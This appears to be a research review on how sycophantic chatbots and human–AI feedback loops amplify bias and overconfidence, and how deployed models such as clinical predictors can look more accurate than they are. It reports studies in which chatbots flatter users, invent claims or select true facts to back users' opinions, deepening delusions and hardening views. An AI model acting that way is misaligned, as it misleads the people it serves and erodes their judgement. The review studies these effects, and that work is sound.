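After long conversations with chatbots, some users have become convinced that they had made a fundamental mathematical discovery or were living in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. In two of the best known, the users came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them but kept spiralling into delusion. Case reports cannot establish what the chatbot contributed, so *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates the process.

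Their simulated user starts out 50% sure that a statement is true. In each round, she says that it is true or false, with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot receives two new facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. An impartial reply reports one of them at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she just gave, even if the chatbot has to invent it. The user then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the reply was impartial. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, from none of the replies being sycophantic to all of them, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

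Each claim multiplies her odds by 1.5, so she needs twelve more false signals than true ones to get there. That happens in under 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot. It happens in half of conversations with a chatbot whose replies are all sycophantic, because the first opinion she voices is equally likely to be right or wrong and every later reply supports it. Even when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, the rate was significantly above the impartial baseline.

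Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented claims as often as the sycophantic one but ignored what the user had said. The simulated user spiralled less often with this chatbot at every level they tested. Some of the spiralling with the sycophantic chatbot therefore came from its adapting to what the user said, not just from its inventing claims.

They then tried two remedies. One restricted the chatbot to true facts. The other warned the user how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, and she estimated from the conversation how often this one was being sycophantic.

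| | Unsuspecting user | Warned user |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot may invent facts** | More spirals at every level of sycophancy, up to half of all conversations | Far fewer, but still above the baseline when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic |
| **Chatbot reports only true facts** | Fewer than with invented facts, but still rising with sycophancy | Fewer than for an unsuspecting user, but above the baseline from 20% upwards |

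A chatbot that tells only the truth can still reinforce a false opinion by choosing which facts to mention. When the user voices the false opinion, an impartial reply supports it 40% of the time. A chatbot that can choose between two true facts finds one that supports it 64% of the time ($1-0.6^2$), so most of the true facts she hears support the false opinion.

Even a user who has been warned about sycophancy has trouble detecting it when it is moderate. If the chatbot invents support for her belief in nearly every reply, she soon notices that it always agrees and stops listening to it. If it does so in a third of its replies, the agreement is hard to tell from chance. Sycophancy is harder still to detect when the chatbot selects true facts that support her belief, and Chandra and colleagues found that a warned user was more vulnerable to this than to invented support.

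The laws of probability do limit how badly a warned user can do. If her understanding of the chatbot is correct, her chance of becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most about 1%, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers equally likely. The "ideal Bayesians" who spiral half the time are unsuspecting users who reason flawlessly from a false idea of where their evidence comes from. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase above the baseline would affect many people when hundreds of millions use these systems. That is fair, although the simulated user has no friends to ask and never looks anything up. Real people have other sources, though in some of the reported cases they withdrew from them.

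### Politics and quarrels

The simulations assume that people treat agreement as evidence. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested how agreement affects real political opinions, in three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot and considered it unbiased, but considered the one that challenged them highly biased.

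The agreeable chatbot also made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, which is the error that Moore and Healy call overplacement. Political attitudes have no correct answers to check against, so the increase in certainty cannot be scored as overconfidence in the same way.

Rathje and colleagues found that validation explained why people enjoyed the agreeable chatbot, while a one-sided selection of facts explained why their views became more extreme and certain. Removing the validation would therefore make a chatbot less pleasant but do little to stop it from hardening opinions.

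People also want support in arguments with friends or partners. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Science*) first compares eleven models with human advisers and finds that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. It then reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns.

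On a seven-point scale, participants who got the sycophantic version rated themselves more in the right by 2.0 and 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and by 1.0 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who got sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% better and were 13% more inclined to return to the sycophantic chatbot with similar questions.

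Telling people that a human had written the reply made them trust it more but did not detectably change its effect on their sense of being right. What did make a difference was how objective they thought the adviser was: the more objective it seemed, the more a sycophantic reply convinced them. This is what the arithmetic of the five agreements would predict. Someone who thinks an adviser is objective has reason to believe that it would have disagreed if she were wrong, so she gives its agreement more weight. (Cheng and colleagues measured perceived objectivity and did not manipulate it, so people may instead have called the adviser objective because it had convinced them.)

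These experiments compared the agreeable chatbot with one that disapproved of what the user had done. They did not include a group without a chatbot, or one with a neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was in the right, so a stronger sense of being right was not necessarily a mistake.

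### When agreeable advice moved people the other way

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people who made the same decisions without a chatbot, and their results are the strongest evidence against the worry. They recruited 1,510 American adults and used 30 decision tasks assembled by other economists, so they couldn't pick tasks to suit a particular result. The tasks included dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments, estimating tax bills and judging a government policy. Each person did ten. After reading about a task, participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first spent about three minutes discussing it with a chatbot. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Both versions ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

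The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It flattered people, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way they were already leaning. But it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together. The table gives the gap between the two groups' final choices, in standard deviations.

| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerations supporting the user's leaning | | 62% | 77% |
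| Gap between the two sides' final choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The gap shrank by about a fifth with the ordinary chatbot, and the estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee, had an increase that was close to statistically significant. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was indistinguishable from the gap without any chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% of them expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further apart.

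The proposed explanation is that the chatbot told people things they had overlooked. Although 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, about 38% did not, and the user was less likely to have thought of those. The results fit this account. On tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors (by 0.12 standard deviations), which rules out the possibility that it merely made their choices more random. Extra time to think cannot fully explain the results either, because both chatbots gave people that time and only the less sycophantic one narrowed the gap.

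The experiment is also evidence against the claim that people want flattery. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is compatible with the preferences that Rathje, Cheng and their colleagues found, because they compared agreement with disagreement, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot that already agreed with users to one that agreed even more. People may like a chatbot that agrees with them and still find constant approval tiresome.

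People still became more certain of their decisions, even as they moved away from their first leanings. After they talked to the ordinary chatbot, their certainty rose by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 on the others. Some of that increase was justified, because their answers had improved. It is unclear whether overconfidence also rose, since the changes in certainty and accuracy are on different scales. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more and reduced errors less than the ordinary one, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant. A chatbot can therefore add confidence without adding as much accuracy, even when it does not make people's choices more extreme.

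### What separates the settings

The results of these experiments differ partly because the researchers made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared using an ordinary chatbot with using none, while Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that took the other side. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found that standard models had no effect on political attitudes, but that models explicitly instructed to be sycophantic or the opposite sometimes shifted them. The economic experiment confirmed that more sycophancy pushes people towards their original view, and none of these results contradicts that.

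The share of the evidence that goes against the user seems to matter most. Among Conlon and Schwardmann's measures of sycophancy, the proportion of supporting considerations best predicted how far people's choices moved, and flattery was the worst predictor. This agrees with Rathje and colleagues' finding about one-sided facts. A straight line through the results for the ordinary and more sycophantic chatbots suggests that the narrowing effect would vanish at about 80% supporting considerations and that choices would spread apart above that. The line rests on only two points, but the chatbot that fitted its examples to people's guesses about even numbers gave close to 100% supporting evidence, and people using it made almost no progress.

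A chatbot also has less to contribute when the subject is a quarrel. When it discusses a tax schedule, it can do the calculation, and it may correct the user while telling her how well she is doing. In a quarrel it has only her account to go on. It can remind her that the other person may see things differently, but Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to do even that, and without that reminder the reply gives her only agreement.

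Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity or self-image is at stake. Politics and quarrels are such cases. But few people's self-image depends on whether three numbers go up by two, and the default chatbot still left them confident and wrong. An emotional stake may strengthen the effect without being necessary for it.

Researchers have tested the effect of longer conversations least. The puzzle took three rounds, the quarrels eight turns and the economic decisions about three minutes. By contrast, the simulated users who spiralled had up to a hundred rounds, and the people in the reported cases sometimes talked to a chatbot for weeks. Conlon and Schwardmann saw no change in their results between the first and last of the ten tasks, but each task covered a new subject, so no belief could strengthen from one task to the next. At the MIT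 Initiative on the Digital Economy, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo are running an experiment on how people respond to different levels of sycophancy, with a focus on AI advice about economic decisions. To test the loop itself, researchers would have to follow one belief through a long conversation and compare an ordinary model with one that answers each question without seeing the user's stated beliefs.

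## How bias grows when models learn from people and people from models

A feedback loop can also run through many people and several models. Developers train a model on people's judgements, other people learn from its answers, and their judgements may later go into the training data for the next model. If each step exaggerates an error a little, a small error in the first group's judgements could become a large one that most users share.

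Researchers have mostly studied this loop as a source of bias, meaning systematic error in one direction. Someone can be biased without being overconfident. For example, a person who calls too many faces sad may still be appropriately unsure about each one. The main experiments measured bias, so they provide only indirect evidence about overconfidence.

### One turn of the loop

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) began with a task in which people make a small error. Fifty people saw arrays of twelve faces for half a second each and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were sadder than the midpoint of the scale, but people called 53% of them "more sad". The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of them sad. The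 network called 65% of the new arrays "more sad".

Fifty new people then did the task, first alone and then with the network. Alone, they called 49.9% of the arrays "more sad". On each of the next 300 arrays, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time, rising from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they must have learned its tendency from earlier arrays.

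Practice without the network reduced bias instead. The first group's bias was largest at the start and shrank over time, and the new group had also lost a small initial bias before they began working with the network.

A chain made up only of people did not amplify the bias. Another 50 people took the network's place, studied 100 of the original answers and then judged ten arrays. They called 54.8% of them "more sad", which was not statistically different from the first group's rate. A final group called 50.6% "more sad" when judging alone and 51.5% after seeing these people's answers, a change small enough to be chance.

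Glickman and Sharot call the result a feedback loop, but they did not train a second network on the final group's answers. The experiment covers one turn of the loop, and the growth of bias over further turns is a prediction.

### Why the network exaggerates

To find out why the network had amplified the bias, the researchers retrained it on labels of different quality. In the table, bias is the percentage of "more sad" answers minus 50.

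| Training labels | Labels that were right | Bias in the labels | Network's accuracy | Network's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| True labels, with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random labels, slightly more of them "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

When the labels are random, the faces don't help the network predict them. It can learn only that "more sad" is slightly more common, so its best strategy is to give that answer every time, which matches 53% of the labels. If the labels are accurate, the network can predict nearly all of them from the faces and gains little from learning that "more sad" is slightly more common.

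People's answers fall between these extremes. Suppose that, of 100 arrays, 35 are clearly sad, 35 are clearly happy and 30 are hard to tell. People get the clear ones right 70% of the time and call 60% of the hard ones "more sad". The number of "more sad" labels is then

$$35\times0.7+35\times0.3+30\times0.6=53.$$

A network that always picks the more common label will call all the clearly sad arrays and all the hard ones "more sad", which makes 65. (These numbers are invented to match the experiment's percentages. The real network learned much less from the faces, since this imaginary one would be right 85% of the time.)

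The imaginary network could have learned the labels' frequencies perfectly and still increased the bias, because it turns a 60% chance into a definite answer. This also hides its uncertainty from users. If it had displayed 60% for the hard arrays, users would at least have known that these were close calls.

A model's overconfidence does not reliably indicate how much it amplifies bias. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) varied the size of image classifiers and found that amplification rose with overconfidence in the larger ones but fell as overconfidence rose in the smaller ones. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) found that training also affects amplification. There was almost none after short training or with strong regularization, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its data too closely. In models with many parameters relative to their data,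 amplification grew with longer training and then levelled off.

### The source of the advice and its label

People might have picked up more bias from the network because its answers were more biased or because they thought more highly of an AI. To tell these explanations apart, Glickman and Sharot added two groups of 50 people each. One group saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and the other saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI.

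| Who gave the answers | Who users thought gave them | Rise in "more sad" answers over baseline | Users changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| Network | Person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 points | 11% |

Both the source of the answers and their label affected how much bias people acquired. When people thought the network's answers came from a person, they acquired only about three-fifths as much bias. Since the answers came from the same network, the difference must come from how users treated them, which meets one of the criteria for an interaction effect.

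The label mainly affected whether people changed their answers in a disagreement. They did so about as often for people labelled as an AI as for the real network. Whether the source was actually human or AI had a clearer effect than the label on how much bias they learned. In the statistical analysis, the label affected how fast the bias grew over the blocks, but its effect on the average bias was unclear.

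The network's answers were also easier to learn from. They leaned towards "more sad" by 15 points, while the human answers leaned by about 5 and came from 50 people who made different mistakes. So the human-only chain does not prove that people never amplify one another's biases. One person with a strong and consistent bias might have influenced others as much as the network did, at least if that person's answers were labelled as coming from an AI.

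Most of the amplification happened during training, when a bias of 3 points grew to 15. The users then moved towards the network's level of bias, becoming much more biased than people working alone, but even in the last block they were less biased than the network. People's confidence shifted in the same way in the experiments by Sun and colleagues.

### Learning from accurate and inaccurate systems

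People can learn accuracy from an AI system as well as errors. In Glickman and Sharot's second experiment, 120 people watched dots move across a screen and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They worked with three algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one overestimated by 25 percentage points on average, and one made errors of about the same size in both directions. On each trial, before seeing the algorithm's answer, people gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to give the algorithm's.

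On average, people's own estimates were too high by 0.6 points when they worked alone and by 2.7 points when they worked with the biased algorithm. The equally inaccurate algorithm that erred in both directions had no detectable effect on their bias. People evidently learned what an algorithm did consistently. With the accurate algorithm, the average size of their errors fell from 15.0 points to 13.5.

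Both effects grew when other groups of 50 worked with a single algorithm for five blocks. People who worked with the biased algorithm overestimated by 5.0 points, and those who worked with the accurate one reduced their errors by 3.6.

Users underestimated the biased algorithm's influence. On a seven-point scale, they rated the accurate algorithm's influence about one point higher, but the researchers calculated that the two had influenced them equally. That calculation is debatable because it has to put a change in bias and a change in accuracy on a common scale. In a simpler comparison, users reported similar influence from the biased algorithm and the one with errors in both directions, although only the biased one had shifted their estimates. This also suggests that they did not notice the biased algorithm's effect.

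Professionals may be no better than others at noticing AI's influence on them. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a senior neuroscientist who uses AI feedback on her grant proposals and isn't worried about its influence because her "mind is active". Glickman and Sharot suggested that awareness of the bias might protect people and called for tests. But according to Requarth, research shows that warning users about biased AI does not help them avoid its effects.

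The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. When the researchers asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the images showed white men. Fifty people viewed these images briefly. Before and after, they chose the most likely financial manager from six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups. They chose the white man 32% of the time before and 38% after. In a control group that viewed abstract patterns, the figure went from 28% to 27%.

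No one had to consult the image generator or accept its advice for this to happen. But people made their second set of choices straight after viewing the images, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long such effects last. According to Scientific American, in three experiments by Vicente and Matute of the University of Deusto, each with about 200 people, non-experts diagnosed a fictional disease from patterns of coloured dots and kept the AI's bias after they stopped using it.

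### From bias to confidence

People rated their confidence in only one of Glickman and Sharot's three main experiments, the dots task. Before they worked with an algorithm, their ratings averaged 0.56 on a scale from "not confident at all" to "very confident". The main article does not report how the ratings changed afterwards. Even a rise would be hard to interpret, because the ratings are not probabilities and estimates of the percentage of dots vary in how close they are, rather than being right or wrong.

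Bias can grow without overconfidence growing. The network trained on people's answers was more biased than they were but slightly more accurate, at 66% against 63%. Its accuracy and bias together imply that about 62% of its "more sad" answers were right, compared with 73% of its "more happy" ones. A user who was 66% confident in every answer would be overconfident by about 4 points on the "more sad" answers and underconfident by 7 on the "more happy" ones. Because the network said "more sad" more often, these errors would average out to zero.

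PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* reports an experiment in which people were less confident in their decisions and changed their answers more often when they believed their partner was a machine, although they performed no worse. Glickman and Sharot's participants might likewise have followed the supposed AI because they doubted themselves. If so, their bias could have grown while their self-confidence fell.

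A separate experiment, which measured how often people changed their answers, gives better grounds for concern. People with no adviser changed 4.0% of their answers when given the chance, while those whose answer matched the network's changed only 0.3%. If keeping an answer is a sign of confidence, agreement with the network made people more confident.

Agreement also became weaker evidence as people learned the network's bias. Suppose a user has come to see ambiguous faces as sad because the network usually calls them sad. When the network then agrees with her, the agreement reflects what she learned from it, but she may take it for an independent second opinion. This is the same double counting as in the two-source example, except that the user and the network share a learned bias instead of an X-ray. The experiment makes such double counting plausible, but establishing it would require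 people's stated probabilities before and after each agreement, along with their accuracy.

### When models learn from their own answers

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, followed models through many rounds of training. In each round, developers expand the existing data with $m$ new examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the current model, then train a new model on everything.

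Suppose a data set contains photographs of female healthcare workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, and nothing in a photograph shows which is which. The most accurate strategy is to label everyone a nurse. If those labels enter the next data set, the share of nurses rises. A model that labels a random two-thirds as nurses and the rest as doctors makes more mistakes but leaves the share unchanged.

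Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias of the resulting model stays close to the bias of its training data. The average gap must be at most $\delta$, whatever the labels are. Unlike ordinary calibration, this property concerns how often a model gives each answer, not how sure it is.

If the method meets this condition and $\delta$ does not grow as the data set does, the bias can never exceed its original level by more than

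$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

The bound is the sum of a shrinking series. Training adds at most $\delta$ of bias. In the long run, the model supplies a share $r=k/(m+k)$ of the labels, so the next round brings back at most $r\delta$, the one after that $r^2\delta$, and so on, for a total of at most $\delta/(1-r)$. If $\delta$ is 2 points, the limit is 4 points when the model supplies half the new labels and 10 points when it supplies four-fifths.

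The experiments show that the growth of bias depends heavily on $\delta$. In a set of images that was half dogs, $\delta$ was small. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied four-fifths of the new labels, the share of images it called dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. When the model supplied half the new labels, the share rose by 0.3 points. Accuracy improved in both cases because the data set kept growing, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the bias.

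The second experiment used photographs of activities in which about 70% of the labels were "female". The first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. This 20-point gap makes the bound useless, because when half the new labels come from the model, the bound allows a rise of 40 points, from 70% to an impossible 110%. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 95% of the time when half its new labels came from earlier models, and 97% when four-fifths did. For activities that the data associated with men, the bias toward "male" grew.

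The third experiment had GPT-2, an early language model, complete sentences. One version drew words at random from the likelier options, and the other searched for the most probable sentence. Both had some tendency to repeat quotation marks. After 13 rounds, the average number per completion had gone from 0.4 to 0.6 with random drawing, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with the search. The second increase was larger than the predicted limit. (The researchers had estimated $\delta$ from the first model alone, which can make it too low.)

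The face network would fail the condition badly. With random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" 100% of the time, so its $\delta$ is at least 47 points. Choosing each answer at random, in proportion to its probability, would remove most of that gap, but few doctors would want a diagnosis chosen this way. Showing the probabilities would keep the same information without adding random mistakes.

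The bound also assumes that people's new labels stay the same whatever the models do. Glickman and Sharot's results suggest otherwise. If people take on a fraction $c$ of the model's added bias, a rough extension of the same sum gives a limit of

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\times\frac{\delta}{1-c}.$$

If $\delta$ is 2 points and half the labels come from the model, the limit rises from 4 points to 8 when people move halfway to the model. If they move all the way, the bias grows without limit because their labels no longer correct it.

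*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that this feedback loop is already making each generation of models more distorted than the last. It cites evidence that models exaggerate biases in their training data, and hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system reproduced its racial preferences almost exactly. This evidence supports the effect of people on models and of models on people separately, but whether the bias compounds over generations also depends on how many new labels come from the model and how far people move towards its judgments.

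### Convergence on a shared belief

The theories so far address only bias, but Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) also address confidence in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They propose that a loop between users and language models can lead a whole population to settle on a false belief and hold it so firmly that contrary evidence hardly matters.

In one mathematical model, an AI and $N-1$ users estimate the same unknown quantity. Each has a best estimate and a precision, which is higher when the estimate is more certain. At every step, each makes a new noisy measurement. A user also multiplies the AI's precision by her trust in the AI, $\lambda_2$, and adds the result to her own precision. The AI does the same with each user's precision, using trust $\lambda_1$. Users assume that the AI's information is independent of theirs, although the AI has learned from them.

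Suppose there are 100 users and both kinds of trust are 0.1. One user's belief carries one unit of precision. The AI counts it as 0.1 and passes it on to 100 users, who each count it as 0.01. Together they have gained one unit, although nobody has measured anything new. In general, each unit comes back as

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

units. Below 1, old evidence fades as it circulates and everyone eventually finds the right value. At exactly 1, it returns at full strength. Beliefs in the simulations still moved towards the truth, but people became overconfident because their precision grew faster than their evidence. At 1.1, every simulation settled on a false value. The accidents of the first few measurements had multiplied so quickly that later ones could not correct them.

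This model produces overconfidence, unlike the experiments on faces. As in the two-source example, the cause is double counting. Here, users count their own belief again when it comes back to them.

Qiu and colleagues consider the condition for lock-in fairly weak, since trust only slightly above 0.1 is enough with 100 users. But they acknowledge that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows. If the AI gave all its users together only as much weight as one of them, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/(N-1)$ and the condition would reduce to $\lambda_2>1$, meaning users would have to trust the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI can work out without learning it from people, both of which should make lock-in less likely.

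The researchers simulated this process in words, with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, playing the users. Each held an opinion taken from a Reddit debating forum, on subjects such as population decline. Another copy played an authority that read all the opinions and sent back a summary. The simulations ran for up to 200 rounds, and the opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. However, the simulated users were told how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence during the debate. The topics also had no agreed right answer, so the simulations cannot show whether the opinions converged on something false.

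Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If newer models were feeding users' own ideas back to them, variety should fall faster after each new version was released.

On the main measure, messages were less varied after all three updates for which there were data. Over the longer term, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not.

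Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they do not know why variety fell. A new version might attract different uses, or lead people to settle into a few tasks it does well. The researchers suggest that AI companies could run randomized trials, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's replies. Anyone running such trials would also need to ask people what they believe and how sure they are, because a user who writes about fewer subjects may not have become more certain about any of them.

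## How deployment can make a model look more accurate than it is

An organisation usually judges its model by how well past predictions matched outcomes. A hospital compares predicted deaths with actual deaths, and a lender compares predicted defaults with missed payments. This works if the outcomes would have been the same without the model. But once doctors and loan officers act on the predictions, they change the outcomes used to judge the model. Retraining on those outcomes can amplify the model's bias, and even without retraining, they can give managers and users too much confidence in the model.

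A deployed model can look more accurate than it is because its predictions bring about the outcomes they forecast, because users' agreement is treated as the right answer, or because the decisions it led to keep its mistakes from being recorded.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose a hospital treats everyone who has a certain cancer. The patients fall into two groups of equal size, and 50% of group A survive, compared with 70% of group B. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly ranks group A's chance of survival lower. The treatment is unpleasant, so doctors reserve it for patients with better prospects. They stop treating group A, and survival in that group falls to 30%.

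| | Survival in group A | Survival in group B | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, doctors treat everyone | 50% | 70% | 0.60 |
| After, doctors treat only group B | 30% | 70% | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die for every hundred in group A, and the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) works out when a model can harm patients and still look accurate after deployment. It calls a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. In the paper's example, a medical centre wants to spare some people with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts shorter survival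 for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

The model accurately forecast who would survive, but the doctors mistook this for a forecast of whom the treatment would help. They could not have discovered the mistake from the old records, because every patient in those records had received the treatment.

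A rising AUROC is sometimes a good sign, though, depending on whom doctors treated before the model was deployed and whom they treat now. The table gives van Amsterdam and colleagues' results for cases where doctors used to treat everyone or no one.

| Treated before | Treated now | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
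| No one | Patients at low risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients at low risk | Harm | Benefit |

The first row covers many preventive drugs. Suppose a model sorts patients into two groups of equal size, and without treatment 40% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group would have heart attacks. A new drug, given only to the high-risk group, halves that group's rate to 20%. The model's AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the drug worked. A manager who looked only at AUROC would keep the cancer model and withdraw the heart attack model.

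*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts a forecast of readmission, which can prompt care that keeps the patient out of hospital, with a forecast of death, which can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to prevent over-treatment of patients with a poor outlook, but they do not show that the score has harmed anyone. Their evidence consists of proofs and simulations. In the simulations, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUROC without any extreme treatment effect.

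### Why staying calibrated means that nothing changed

Checking calibration would have exposed the problem in the cancer example. The model predicted a 50% chance of survival for group A, which was accurate before deployment but 20 percentage points too high afterwards.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $f(x)$ be the model's predicted chance of survival for group $x$. If the model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then

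$$P(\text{survival}\mid x,\ \text{old treatment})=f(x)=P(\text{survival}\mid x,\ \text{new treatment}).$$

So for each group, either doctors did not change the treatment or the change did not affect survival. A hospital that reports unchanged calibration as a success has shown that using the model did not change the outcome it predicts.

The paper concludes that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which goes slightly too far, because ending a treatment that does not prolong life still spares patients its side effects. The proof also covers only a model with a single yes-or-no feature. With many features, patients with the same score can differ, and better survival for some could offset worse survival for others and leave the model calibrated.

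Retraining the model on the new records would remove the warning. The model would give patients in group A a 30% chance of survival, and 30% of them would survive, so it would be calibrated again. The model would not be overconfident, but the doctors would be if they took these figures as proof that treating group A is futile. Nobody in group A receives the treatment any more, so no new evidence can change their minds.

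### When agreement counts as accuracy

Many systems are used for tasks that have no outcome as clear as survival. If a model suggests how to categorize a complaint or reply to a customer, it is easiest to record whether the user accepted the suggestion.

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and users accept 93% of its correct advice and 80% of its wrong advice (roughly the rates in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment). If the organisation counts every accepted answer as correct, the model's measured accuracy is

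$$0.70\times0.93+0.30\times0.80=0.891,$$

or about 89%. If the model also claims to be 89% confident, it looks perfectly calibrated on average, although it is overconfident by 19 points.

The measure also changes little with the model's actual accuracy. A model that was always wrong would still score 80%, compared with 93% for one that was always right. Raising accuracy from 70% to 80% adds only 1.3 points, while making the model's wrong answers more convincing, so that users accept 90% of them, adds 3 points. Developers who worked to improve this score would therefore gain more by making wrong answers persuasive than by making the model more accurate.

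In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested something close to this with 410 people. Participants labelled excerpts from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccine decisions, by choosing from a list of themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some participants worked alone, while others saw suggestions from a language model.

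People largely accepted the labels the language models suggested, which significantly changed the final labels. They worked no faster than people without suggestions, but in the main set of conversations they felt more confident in their answers. When the researchers used these labels to evaluate the language models, the models' measured performance rose significantly. An organisation may therefore be comparing a model partly with that model's own suggestions, even if people have reviewed every label.

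Some of the rise in measured accuracy may have been real. The themes in an excerpt are partly a matter of interpretation, and the model may have suggested some that people had missed. Participants who saw its suggestions also failed simple comprehension checks no more often than those who didn't. But labels made with the model's help can't show how much of the improvement is real.

### Errors that vanish from the record

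If developers retrain a model on records that its own predictions have influenced, its measured error can keep shrinking. Researchers call this a hidden feedback loop when the predictions affect the later data unintentionally. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) builds on Khritankov's earlier work, which used the example of a house-price model that learns from purchases it has influenced.

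In their simulations, a model predicts a number for each item, and the recorded value is either the true one or a user's version of the prediction. The model then learns from the recorded values, and the cycle repeats. Two settings control this loop. Usage is the share of recorded values that come from predictions. Adherence sets how far users stray from a prediction, relative to the model's current measured error. Despite the name, higher adherence means that users follow predictions more loosely, and 0 means that they copy them exactly.

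| Usage | Adherence setting | Measured error over time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | Shrinks towards zero |
| 10% | 0.9 | Stays about the same |
| 100% | 3 | Keeps growing |

In the first row, the recorded values come to match the predictions regardless of the true values. This happened even with synthetic data that had a curved relationship, which the linear model could not otherwise have fitted well. In the last row, users depart so far from the predictions that each round adds more noise than the last, so a feedback loop can also make a model look worse than it is.

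Veprikov and colleagues prove that the measured errors shrink to zero under some conditions and spread without limit under others. Their experiments used only synthetic data and simple regression models, so they don't show how often real systems meet either set of conditions.

### House prices that follow the estimate

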